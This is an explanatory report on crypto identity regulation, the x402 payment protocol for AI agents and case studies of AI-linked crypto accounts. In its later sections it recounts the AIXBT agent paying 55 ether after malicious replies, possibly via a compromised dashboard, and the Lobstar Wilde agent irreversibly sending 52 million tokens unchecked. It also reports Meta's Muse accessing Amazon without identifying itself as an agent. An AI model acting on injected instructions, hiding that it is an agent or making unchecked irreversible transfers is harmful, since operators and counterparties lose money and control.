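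FATF distinguishes a primary market from a secondary one. In the primary market, customers buy new tokens from the issuer for dollars or return tokens for dollars. The issuer identifies these customers, most of which are exchanges and other institutions. They then sell the tokens on. In the secondary market, a token may pass from an exchange to Ana, then to an agent, then to a data supplier. The issuer does not have the names of these later holders.

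EU law puts most of the duties on the issuer and the firms that serve holders. The EU's crypto regulation, MiCA, allows only banks and licensed electronic money companies to issue a token tied to a single currency, such as the dollar, and both already have to identify their customers. Issuing a token tied to a basket of assets does not by itself create this duty. However, regulators can refuse to authorise issuers of these tokens if their business model creates a serious risk of money laundering, and FATF notes that the lack of a supervised intermediary may count against them.

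In the US, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 set federal rules for dollar stablecoins. The rules take effect no later than January 2027. They treat an approved issuer as a financial institution under the main US law against money laundering. The issuer must monitor and report suspicious transactions, comply with sanctions, and be able to block tokens. It must also have a customer identification programme for its own account holders, who may not include people who get the tokens from an exchange or another wallet.

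In August 2026 the debate turned to those other holders. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) reported that regulators wanted the identification rules to explicitly cover secondary-market firms that have customer relationships. Someone who obtained tokens elsewhere may also become the issuer's customer when they redeem them directly with the issuer. If a bank in the chain has already identified that person, the issuer would like to rely on the bank's check, which raises the question of who is liable if the bank made a mistake.

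The change would be moderate for exchanges. As money transmitters, they already have to verify customers, so it would mainly replace their own procedures with a more detailed federal list. The change could matter much more for wallet companies that currently ask for little more than an email address. If the rules treated an agent wallet as a customer relationship, the company might have to identify the person behind it before the agent could spend any money.

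There is a reasonable case for requiring wallet companies to check their users' identities. The wallet company is often the last firm that could ask, because the next several payments may all be between programs. It also has an ongoing relationship with the user, which the issuer doesn't. But a company that only supplies software has no more control over the money than a leather wallet maker has over cash. This objection is weaker when the company keeps the keys on its servers, since it then takes part in every payment. Strict rules for wallet companies would also give operators a reason to use free software and keep the key themselves, in which case nobody would screen their payments.

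An issuer could instead require every holder of its token to be identified, by writing an "allow-list" of approved addresses into the token's contract. Some tokenised investment funds do this. FATF describes a Swiss institution that plans to issue a Swiss franc stablecoin this way. Self-custodied wallets could be added to the list only after a bank or crypto service provider had verified the holder. Hong Kong lets applicants for stablecoin licences start with an allow-list while they work out how to manage a more open system.

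An allow-list would extend identity checks to every payment, including payments between programs. Most issuers prefer to block bad addresses after the fact, which is less intrusive and much better for sales. A token that anyone can accept is more useful than one that requires both sender and recipient to be approved, and people who dislike allow-lists can hold USDC or USDT instead.

### Privacy, exclusion and the regulators' answers

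Sharing a crypto customer's identity reveals more than sharing a bank customer's. A bank that receives Ana's name with a payment learns about that one payment, but a crypto firm that learns which wallet Ana controls can see every payment that wallet has ever made or received. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, raised this objection to FinCEN's 2020 proposal on self-custodied wallets. The proposal would also have let the government collect the names of wallet owners who had never opened an account at the reporting firm.

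Firms can also lose the personal data they collect. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy customer records. The criminals obtained details of nearly 70,000 people, including home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Such a leak is physically dangerous for someone with a lot of crypto, because a thief who forces them to transfer it can keep the money.

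Regulators answer that banks have worked under similar rules for decades, and that without names investigators could follow stolen money but rarely find the thief. In the EU, firms may use travel rule data only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, and general data protection law applies to that data. These are fair answers to the complaint that the rules are unusual or unlimited. They don't address the public ledger, which makes a leaked name so revealing, or the risk of leaks that firms create by collecting identity documents.

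Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many more have documents that a foreign exchange will not accept. Some of these people use stablecoins because their local currency is losing value, which FATF recognises as a reason for the tokens' growth.

FATF favors proportionate checks. Its guidance on financial inclusion allows simpler checks for accounts with low limits, and FATF suggests that transaction limits could make allow-lists exclude fewer people. It also acknowledges that an allow-list may drive away people who want privacy. The benefit of this flexibility depends on whether companies use it. A firm that faces a large fine for admitting a criminal, and earns only a few cents from a poor customer, has good reason to ask for the full set of documents anyway.

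A small capped account would suit many AI agents, which may need only a few dollars at a time. But FATF designed the exception for people who have trouble proving who they are, and the only person to identify behind a program is its operator. If the operator has documents, the exclusion argument doesn't justify leaving them unidentified. The privacy argument still applies, because the operator may not want every purchase the agent makes linked to their passport.

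### One identified buyer, any number of programs

These rules all leave one large gap. A person can buy crypto assets under their own name and give them to a program, even where regulators are strict and everyone is honest.

Suppose Ana lives in Germany and is testing a hundred AI agents that will buy and sell data from one another. She buys €2,000 of a stablecoin from a licensed exchange, passes its identity check, and withdraws the tokens to her own wallet. Because the amount is above €1,000, the exchange makes her show that she controls the wallet. She then sends €20 to each agent's address. On a cheap network such as Base, the hundred transfers would cost about 13 cents at the earlier illustrative fee of an eighth of a cent each.

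Every firm in this example has done what the law requires. The exchange knows Ana and has confirmed that the first wallet is hers. It has no further role, and the hundred payments from her wallet fall outside the travel rule. She is also a user in FinCEN's sense, because she is spending her own money for her own purposes. If she charged other people to fund their agents, she might well be a money transmitter. Either way, it would be illegal for her to fund a crime or pay someone under sanctions.

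A bank customer can do something similar by withdrawing €2,000 in cash and handing it out, but a program can't take physical cash. If the agents paid from Ana's bank account, the bank could stop them by closing it. The exchange can close her account too, but the agents could still spend the tokens they already have. The issuer could freeze those tokens, though it would first need a reason to look at them.

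An investigator can trace the hundred addresses back to Ana's wallet and ask the exchange for her name. This is a good way to find the person responsible for as long as she runs the agents. It becomes less useful if she gives an agent's key to someone else, or if the agents earn money from strangers and use it to fund new ones. After a few such steps, an investigator who has her name knows who bought the original €20 of cryptocurrency, but may not know who can now switch the program off.

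Smaller limits would not change this much. If the EU checked control of the wallet for transfers of any size, Ana would still pass. A cap on withdrawals would slow her down, along with everyone else who uses self-custody. An allow-list could extend the checks to the agents' addresses, but Ana might register all hundred as hers. Regulators might accept this, because each program would then have a known person behind it, much as with a bank account. An allow-list would work only for the tokens that had one, and the agents could still hold ether.

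The system therefore identifies people when they enter or leave it through a firm, and a person who passes one check can fund any number of wallets. If agents earn more than they spend, Ana can likewise collect their tokens and sell them through her account, though the exchange may ask where the tokens came from.

Regulators can accept this as long as most people eventually want ordinary money. FATF is watching for signs that stablecoins could become widely usable for goods and services "with little or no reliance" on the ramps, but says there is still not much data. If more sellers accept stablecoins directly, there will be fewer occasions for anyone to ask who sent them.

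## Paying suppliers in crypto without cashing out

An agent needs an off-ramp only for bills it must pay in ordinary money. If a supplier accepts stablecoins, the agent can pay with them directly, and the supplier, rather than the agent, must pass an exchange's identity check to turn them into dollars. The most widely used system for such purchases is x402. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now maintains it.

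The name comes from HTTP, the rules browsers and web servers use to communicate. Every server reply carries a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), the web's engineers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997 for a time when people would pay for web content as easily as they loaded a page.

That time never came. Visa blames card fees, which made very small payments uneconomic. Allen and colleagues put more weight on the buyer's effort, because deciding whether an article is worth three cents is more trouble than the three cents are worth. They point out that small payments still did not catch on after cryptocurrencies made them cheaper, which supports their explanation. A program can make thousands of these decisions an hour under a policy its operator sets once.

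### One purchase, step by step

Suppose one of Ana's agents needs a weather forecast. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses a similar example, with a price of one cent in USDC on Base. The purchase works like this:

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the forecast.
2. The server replies with status 402 and its terms. These include the price, the token, the address to pay, and a number that stops anyone from using the same payment twice.
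3. The agent signs an authorisation to move one cent from its address to the supplier's, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that handles payments for sellers. The facilitator checks that the signature is valid and that the agent has the money. It then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the forecast, along with details of the payment.

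The agent therefore needs no ether. The facilitator can't redirect the money either, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient.

To save time, the server may prepare the forecast as soon as the facilitator has checked the signature, before the payment is on the blockchain. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) traces several kinds of bug to this gap, all of which can leave a supplier unpaid for something it delivered. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* describes the opposite failure, produced on a test version of Base, in which the buyer paid and the server responded by demanding payment again. Losing one cent hardly matters, but an agent that makes a million purchases needs to keep track of what it received.

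### Who could ask for a name

In the standard exchange, neither the supplier nor the facilitator checks the customer's identity, though any of the companies involved could. The supplier's terms have no field for a customer's name, and the facilitator's basic job is to check a signature and a balance. Wallet screening and issuer freezes don't reveal the buyer's identity to the supplier either. The supplier could make customers register before it answers their requests, and the facilitator could refuse to submit payments from people it doesn't know.

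A strict facilitator would also have competitors. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) notes that anyone can build an x402 server, facilitator or client. A supplier that dislikes one facilitator's rules can find another or run its own.

The law does not clearly require more. If the agent and the supplier both use self-custodied wallets, the travel rule doesn't apply to the payment. Because the facilitator never holds the money, it can reasonably argue that it isn't a money transmitter, though a regulator might disagree if the facilitator did more than pass on signed payments.

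The situation changes if the supplier's address belongs to an exchange. In the EU, that exchange would have to collect information on the sender of every one-cent payment, so a supplier has good reason to collect the payments in its own wallet and send the exchange the total once a month. The exchange then knows who the supplier is, but the supplier can't tell it much about Ana's agent, one of perhaps thousands of anonymous customers.

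### What a one-cent purchase costs

For the card side of the comparison, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the standard US rate for online payments at Stripe, a large payment processor. It is 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a one-cent forecast, the fee would be:

2.9% × $0.01 + $0.30 = $0.30029

The supplier would lose 29 cents on every sale.

x402 itself charges nothing, but somebody has to pay the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days, and put the total network fees at about $355,583. The average is:

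$355,583 / 136,708,672 payments ≈ $0.0026

That is about a quarter of a cent, or 26% of the price of the forecast. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, later published a lower estimate. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that fees took roughly a fifth of a typical payment on Base in August 2026. The median payment there was 0.6 cents, so the fee was about 0.12 cents.

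The supplier receives the full cent because the facilitator pays this fee. Bitquery found only one facilitator on the networks it examined that included a charge in its payments. Others may bill suppliers separately, which would not appear on the ledger. Many may be operating at a loss in the hope of earning money later, so today's price could be partly subsidized.

Comparing x402 with a one-cent card payment also flatters it, because hardly anyone sells one-cent items by card. A data supplier would normally sell prepaid credit. If Ana bought $10 of credit for a thousand forecasts, Stripe's fee would be 59 cents in total:

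| | One-cent card payment | One-cent x402 payment | One forecast from $10 of card credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cost | 30.03 cents | About 0.12 to 0.26 cents | 0.059 cents |
| Who pays it | The supplier | The facilitator | The supplier |
| Smallest purchase | One forecast | One forecast | A thousand forecasts |
| Account with the supplier | Usually | No | Yes |

Prepaid credit costs about half as much per forecast as the lower x402 estimate, but Ana has to open an account and commit $10 to a supplier her agent may use only twice. If the agent wants two forecasts from each of 50 suppliers, she would have to buy $500 of credit to use $1 of it. x402 is cheap for buying a little from many suppliers, and much of the saving comes from not needing an account with each of them.

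Cards become competitive as the price rises. Stripe's fee falls to 10% of the price at about $4.23, and it is $3.20 on a $100 purchase. The processor that Bitquery found charging a fee on Base generally took 1%, which would be $1 on the same purchase. However, it served fewer than 75 merchants, and a card gives the buyer a right to dispute the charge.

### Fifty million payments and $14,000 a day

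Coinbase claimed more than 50 million x402 transactions by February 2026. Two months later, the research arm of the exchange Binance put x402 activity at roughly $14,000 a day, according to FinanceFeeds' *Binance Research* (2026). These figures are compatible because the first counts transactions and the second measures dollar value per day.

Fifty million one-cent payments total only $500,000, which buyers spending $14,000 a day would reach in 36 days. The fifty million is also a running total, so it doesn't show that activity had fallen steeply. *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026) reported in February that x402 transactions had dropped by more than 90%.

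Many of the early payments also bought nothing. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. If Coinbase's total included these payments, they made up more than half of it.

Such payments are easy to produce. The facilitator covers the network fee, so somebody who wants a service to look popular can move the same dollar back and forth at almost no cost. Automated behaviour does not give them away, since a real agent also makes identical tiny payments at all hours. Ling and colleagues therefore looked at whether the money ever left the group of addresses it came from, and sorted the payments into three groups:

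| Where the money went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet or around a closed loop | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| To an address linked with the payer's, often by a common source of funds | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To an address with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

The study calls only the payments in the top row fictitious. Those in the middle row may include a company's internal bookkeeping for real customers, so they are not necessarily fake, but they are not evidence of independent buyers. Of the payments in the bottom row, only $187,861 went to services in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. Real independent trade over the 280 days was between that amount and $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The ledger can't narrow this range because private sellers don't have to be in the catalogue.

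Other filters give results inside that range. Visa, using figures it commissioned from the analytics firm Artemis, counted $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments by 21 April 2026, or roughly $43,000 a day since the launch. This count excludes payments that Artemis identified as artificial. Forkast cites estimates of $28,000 to $40,000 a day. Binance's figure of $14,000 is lower, perhaps because it covers a quieter period or excludes more payments.

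Artemis's estimates of the share of transactions that are artificial have varied widely. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* (2026) reports an average of 64% between November 2025 and early February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%. Another Four Pillars analysis (2026) says the share had fallen to the 20% range, while Forkast puts it at about half. Artemis doesn't publish its detailed method because it fears projects would learn to evade it, so outsiders can't check whether the changes reflect better behaviour or a different filter.

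The average payment is also easy to misread, because a few large transfers raise it. It was 32 cents in Ling and colleagues' data, but the median on Base in August was 0.6 cents. Visa says the average is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents, so it was presumably describing a typical payment.

### The figures from August to October 2026

In the newest detailed count, Bitquery found 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026, across Ethereum, Base and three other networks. The dollar total is misleading because about 88% of the money went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. That contract uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that the two look identical on the ledger, because the web request that makes a payment "x402" happens off the ledger.

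Bitquery therefore used price and destination to pick out the payments likely to come from agents. Two repeating patterns accounted for 83% of these. In one, a single wallet on Base paid a single address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses on the Polygon network sent one-cent payments totaling about $57,000 to a few dozen others. Without the two patterns, about 2.2 million payments a month remained, between thousands of buyers and sellers. Software made these payments too, but the ledger can't show whether that software included an AI model.

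In October 2026 the tracing company Chainalysis published a more optimistic report. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives its headline figure of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* (2026), a Turkish news report, says the figure covers the 16 months to September and counts payments, not users or dollars. Chainalysis must have counted more narrowly than the others, since Ling and colleagues had already found almost 137 million by late June and Bitquery found 9.7 million on Base in August alone.

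Chainalysis also found that 89.3% of wallets that first received money in the second quarter of 2026 received more within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those that started in the third quarter of 2025. It interprets this as a sign that people have moved beyond one-off tests. That is plausible, but the figure includes only wallets that made payments on at least two days, which leaves out many that people tried once and abandoned. Wallets that pass the same money among themselves would also look like customers who keep adding funds.

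A month earlier, Hodge reached a less favourable conclusion in *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), written for TRM Labs. He found that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce. The best-supported reading is that the market is real but tiny, and that the number of payments is a poor measure of its size.

### What an agent can buy

Sellers on x402 mostly offer things that a server can deliver in a single reply. wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* (2026) lists computing power, live web data, programming tools and the services of other AI models. The Turkish report adds financial analysis and code audits. The agent can buy these without becoming anyone's customer in the usual sense, but many neighbouring products still require a verified name:

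| | What sellers offer for a stablecoin payment | What usually requires an identified customer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Search results, web pages, weather, market data | Credit files, medical records and other restricted data |
| Model access | Answers from an AI model, one request at a time | Some of the most capable models, and business contracts |
| Computing | Short jobs on someone else's machine | Large or long-term capacity from the main cloud companies |
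| Other digital services | Code audits, programming tools | Phone numbers in many countries, advertising accounts |
| The physical world | Very little so far | Rent, wages, flights, electricity |

The law requires some of the checks on the right, and sellers choose to require others. OpenAI, for example, began in 2025 to require a government identity document from organisations before they could use some of its models through its programming interface. No bank rule required this, and paying in crypto would not remove the requirement. A company with an approved account might resell access for stablecoins, if its contract allows, but it would then be responsible for what its unnamed customers did.

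Coinbase's catalogue has far fewer active sellers than its length suggests. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers in it that accepted payment on Base. Two companies that generate listings from templates had posted more than three quarters of them. The offers used only 811 payment addresses, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites involved, only 474 still responded with a demand for payment.

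Most sellers give up quickly. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the addresses that took a payment on Base in July received anything in August, and that the median seller in August earned $2.50. But roughly three quarters of the 1,300 or so addresses that took ten or more payments in July were still trading a month later. An agent that needs search results can probably find a steady supplier among them, but a listing for something more unusual may be abandoned.

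Larger purchases may be developing on other networks. Chandler Fang, the founder of the payment company t54, says agents have made more than 10 million payments through its service on the XRP Ledger blockchain, according to COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı* (2026). He says they mostly buy computing power for AI, at about 50 cents or a dollar per task, from more than 200 sellers. These are the company's own claims. On Base, Ling and colleagues connected 29.5 million payments to a group of addresses around t54 and found that only 0.9% reached anyone outside the group. The same may not be true of the XRP Ledger, but the number of payments there doesn't show how many reached outside sellers.

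### Merchants that refuse agents

A merchant can refuse to deal with an agent even if the agent can pay. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel and shop online. Two weeks later, Amazon blocked it. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that users now see a warning that access by an unauthorised AI agent breaks Amazon's terms of use.

Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the service and that Muse did not identify itself as an agent. Meta replied that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods and that the user has to approve every purchase. But users give that approval inside Muse, so Amazon sees only a request from a program and can't confirm that a customer agreed to it. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep people on its own pages, where it sells advertising.

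Crypto would not have helped here. Amazon objected to the agent's access to its site, and paying in USDC would have given the company even less information about the customer. The banks that barred outside agents had a similar objection.

One proposed answer is to identify the person behind the agent. Proof, an identity verification company, has introduced x401, a protocol that lets a website require evidence of who an agent represents before approving a transaction. Proof checks that person against a government identity document and a biometric signature. If large shops adopted x401, an agent could pay them from an unverified wallet, but only after a verified person had vouched for the agent.

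x402 sellers have much less reason to refuse, since programs are the customers they want. A shop that sends a $900 laptop to a stranger's address has to worry about fraud, returns and angry customers. A supplier of one-cent forecasts has already been paid and loses almost nothing if the buyer turns out to be a nuisance.

### Whether crypto is better or only possible

These figures show that agents can pay with crypto, but they don't measure its benefit over centralised payment systems, which is the evidence Allen and colleagues asked for. In March 2026, Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402 that can settle in either crypto or ordinary money.

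Many companies expect to use both cards and stablecoins. Visa thinks cards suit purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, while stablecoins suit tiny payments between programs. Circle describes the same split, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* (2026). Each company benefits from a split that includes its own product, but the fees in the one-cent example also support it.

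Crypto's supporters can reply that fee comparisons miss its main advantage, which is that a blockchain treats programs and people alike and needs no human account holder. Allen and colleagues consider this neutrality a more defensible argument for crypto than the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The argument is also consistent with the prepaid credit comparison, where x402 was more expensive per forecast but let the agent buy from a supplier that had never heard of it.

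How much this is worth depends on who runs the agent. Ana has a passport and a bank card, so with the human-account model she loses some time and some unused credit. Researchers could measure that loss by giving the same tasks to agents with prepaid accounts and agents with x402, then comparing total cost, setup time per supplier, and money lost to bad suppliers. The comparison hardly matters for an operator who can't pass an identity check, or doesn't want to, because prepaid accounts may not be available to them.

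An agent that uses a neutral blockchain also depends on parties that aren't neutral. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it. Bitquery found that 20 wallets submitted nine out of ten of these payments on Base and that a single wallet had funded all 20, so one unidentified operator probably handles most of the traffic. If that operator began to demand names, an agent would have trouble buying from the suppliers that rely on it until they moved to another facilitator.

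## AI-associated accounts that came to hold crypto assets

Software agents that buy things normally spend money their operators gave them. A few AI-associated accounts became famous because they ended up with much more than anyone had planned to give them, and enthusiasts presented them as the first software with wealth of its own.

To judge how independent each account was, it helps to ask where its money came from, who held the private key, who approved its actions, what it spent, and what went wrong. The answers often differ from the headlines, partly because reporters copied one another's figures and partly because nearly all the large sums were paper values, calculated by multiplying the price of one token by the number held.

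### Truth Terminal, the chatbot that strangers made rich

Truth Terminal began as an art project by Andy Ayrey, the founder of a small digital consultancy. He started in March 2024 by having two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, talk to each other about the nature of existence, according to Blockworks' October 2024 timeline, *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The conversations drifted to an obscene internet meme from the 1990s. In April he published a mock research paper, with Claude as co-author, about a religion based on the meme.

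In June 2024 he trained another model on this material and gave it an account on X. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* identifies the model as a version of Llama, which Meta develops and lets anyone download. The account posted jokes, prophecies and claims to be sentient, and soon had a following.

The first money came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who publicly negotiated a grant with the account in July 2024. The bot's posts mentioned a plan to launch a token that only people who engaged with it could buy. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable", asked for a bitcoin address and sent $50,000 in bitcoin, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Ayrey confirmed that the money was a grant to improve the bot.

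A stranger created the token that made Truth Terminal famous, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), on 10 October 2024. They used pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain within minutes. Truth Terminal's account endorsed the token, and its price rose sharply. Many people then repeated the claim that an AI had created its own currency, which Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* corrected within days. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in an online crypto encyclopedia, explains that the bot could only produce text and memes and had no means of creating tokens or trading.

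The bot received its GOAT tokens as gifts. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain analysis firm Arkham, describes how an X user prompted the bot to set up a Solana wallet. After the account posted an address, people began sending it tokens.

Arkham suggests that some people sent Truth Terminal other meme tokens as marketing. Anyone could issue a new token, send some to Truth Terminal, and advertise that the famous AI now held it. This cost almost nothing and could raise the price of the tokens the sender had kept.

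### From $656,000 to $43 million on paper

Reported values for Truth Terminal's holdings differ by a factor of more than sixty. They come from different months and cover different sets of tokens:

| Date | Reported value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $50,000 | Andreessen's bitcoin |
| 15 October 2024 | About $656,000 | The Solana wallet, nearly all of it GOAT |
| Late October 2024 | $3.5 million | The wallet during a later GOAT rally |
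| November 2024 | Over $1 million | The GOAT holding |
| Early 2025 | $43 million | More than 500 kinds of donated token |

Only the bitcoin in the first row could have been sold for roughly its stated value. The rest are paper values.

The October figure is the easiest to check. Arkham counted more than 1.93 million GOAT in the wallet, worth about $635,000, which implies a price of about 33 cents. The ledger records the number of tokens, but the price was changing by the hour. According to Protos, GOAT's total market value was $150 million on the Monday after its launch and $225 million on the Tuesday. It had reached $450 million by the time of the Blockworks timeline. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey's wallet and the bot's together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, which would have been worth about $1.35 million on paper at that market value.

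The $3.5 million figure appears in CoinGape, a crypto news site. Marino and Juels took the figure of over $1 million from a November 2024 report by the research arm of the exchange Binance.

The largest figure, $43 million, comes from an article that CryptoRank, a crypto data site, republished in early 2025. By then, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* had reported that another token had overtaken GOAT in the wallet. According to the CryptoRank article, most of the donated tokens had risen wildly in price in the preceding weeks, and Truth Terminal could not readily sell them without essentially killing the projects behind them. The $43 million therefore mostly reflects meme token prices that winter and is a poor measure of what Truth Terminal could have bought.

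### Ayrey's part in it

Arkham wrote that Truth Terminal could tweet freely and that its story might be an early sign of an economy in which programs have "financial sovereignty". Arkham also conceded that the bot relied on human intermediaries to set up the wallet. Their role continued after the setup.

According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey posted that he was in charge of Truth Terminal's wallet. During the GOAT rally, Brian Armstrong of Coinbase offered Truth Terminal a new wallet, and CoinGape reports that he implied Ayrey entirely controlled the existing one. Armstrong later claimed that agents can own a crypto wallet.

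Ayrey also decided which posts went out. He said in July 2024 that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning bigotry and ideas that are dangerous to spread. Blockworks likewise reported that the AI wrote the posts and Ayrey approved them. The Blockworks writer guessed that Ayrey had also nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of people had been trying to get the bot's attention.

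The filter for offensive content may have left nearly all of the bot's opinions unchanged. But approving a post that praised GOAT could add millions of dollars to the token's market value, and Ayrey held some GOAT himself, also as a gift. None of this suggests that he approved posts in order to profit. Still, he had money at stake and could have stopped any of them, so it is hard to treat the endorsement as purely the act of a machine.

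People also caused the account's later troubles and made its later business decisions. At the end of October 2024, someone took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a new token, which did not require tricking the model.

Ayrey then sold the bot's holding of Fartcoin, another joke token, in a private deal. Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, reports that the sale was conditional on the buyer holding the tokens "responsibly". A private sale makes sense for a holding too large to sell well on a decentralized exchange, but the bot could not have arranged this one because the condition required a person who could negotiate and perhaps sue. A smart contract can lock tokens for a year, but it can't determine whether a buyer is being responsible.

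After a review found that Ayrey was legally responsible for Truth Terminal's wallet and intellectual property, he announced a foundation and a treasury with authority to hire a team and buy computer hardware, CryptoRank reports. His goal for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity".

Like a company, a foundation can own assets, so this is a reasonable way to keep the bot's money separate from Ayrey's. The foundation could even require the people who run it to follow the bot's wishes, as far as anyone can establish them. But those people would still be in charge, and the foundation would own the treasury, not the bot.

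The old valuations of the account are also out of date in 2026. GOAT had lost more than 90% of its peak price by the end of 2025, and the smaller joke tokens in the wallet are unlikely to have done much better. The figure of over $1 million, which dates from November 2024, still circulates. Marino and Juels repeat it, although their references run to May 2026.

### How AIXBT lost 55 ether

AIXBT is an account on X that comments on crypto markets. It runs on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, and a person using the name 0rxbt maintains it. Unlike Truth Terminal, it offered something like an ordinary product, a market analysis tool for traders who held AIXBT tokens.

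On 18 March 2025 the AIXBT account sent about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the money came from a "simulation wallet" that it used to build model portfolios. The wallet held real ether despite its name. The article does not identify who supplied it.

Accounts of the cause conflict. Marino and Juels call it a command injection attack, in which an attacker gets a computer to run commands of their choosing. The Block mentions this only as a possibility and notes that no detailed technical breakdown existed yet. 0rxbt called it a "dashboard access hack" and said it was "not a result of agent manipulation". But The Block also reports that AIXBT paid after two "malicious replies" prompted it to.

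These statements are consistent if the attacker first got into the dashboard used to control the agent and then submitted the two replies through it. The agent would have handled them like any other instructions from that source. On this reading, the attacker got past the security around the agent and did not have to persuade the model from the outside to hand over its money.

Unlike outsiders, 0rxbt had access to the system's records. He also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since traders can forgive a stolen login but would have little use for a trading agent that can be tricked into giving away its ether. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% that day despite his reassurance. His account is still the best available, and the public evidence is not enough to call the incident "command injection".

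The cause of the theft has little bearing on whether the agent was independent. The team had a dashboard from which someone could get the agent to pay. After the theft, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. These steps did not recover the ether, and the team could take them only because it controlled the wallets.

### Lobstar Wilde and the 52 million tokens

Lobstar Wilde is the clearest case of an agent that could spend money without anyone's approval. Its maker, Nik Pash, described it in a February 2026 blog post, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents on a user's own computer. For weeks he let it read and write but gave it no money and no contact with anyone else. Then he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, along with an X account, web search and access to trading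 services.

Pash gave two accounts of the agent's purpose. On 20 February, he announced on X that he had told it to make no mistakes and that it would document its journey to becoming a millionaire, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. In his blog post, he writes that he told it to be itself and have fun. Both may be true, but the second fits the agent's behaviour better.

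As with Truth Terminal, strangers soon created a token in the agent's name without asking. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of all LOBSTAR and named it as the recipient of trading fees, so it received a small payment every time somebody bought or sold the token. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to people who begged for money on X, and publicly mocking them. The mockery attracted readers, some of whom traded the token, which generated more fees for the wallet.

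The expensive mistake started with a software fault. The agent had produced a tool name longer than 200 characters. The company supplying the language model rejected it, and then rejected every later request in that conversation because each one included the faulty message. Pash had to start a new session.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and notes in files, which survived the crash. The framework normally prompts the agent to save anything important before shortening a conversation that has grown too long, but a crash skips that step. The agent had never written down that its wallet already held about 52 million LOBSTAR. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its habit of tipping beggars from them, but not its wallet balance.

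An X user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated all 52 million tokens in the balance as the ones it had just bought, and sent them. At the quoted price, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens, so the agent sent almost 1,500 times that number.

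Reports differ on nearly every number:

- **Tokens sent.** Pash gives 52 million, Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) 52.4 million in its text, and SolanaFloor about 53 million.
- **Paper value.** Pash gives roughly $450,000 and Marino and Juels repeat it. Whale Alert calculates $441,788. ForkLog, a crypto news site, has about $250,000, which matches a post by the agent about "a quarter million dollars".
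- **Intended tip.** The agent posted that it had tried to send $4, and Marino and Juels give $100. Pash's figure of about $300 fits the request for 4 SOL, which the agent's post may have confused with four dollars.

The higher paper value is better supported, because it follows from the number of tokens and the price at the time. Whale Alert also mentions an early theory that the agent had misplaced a decimal point, but Pash, who could read the logs, gives a more detailed explanation. Marino and Juels write that the accident raised the price of SOL by 32%, but Whale Alert's report shows that the rise was in LOBSTAR. SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies, so a tip would not raise its price that much.

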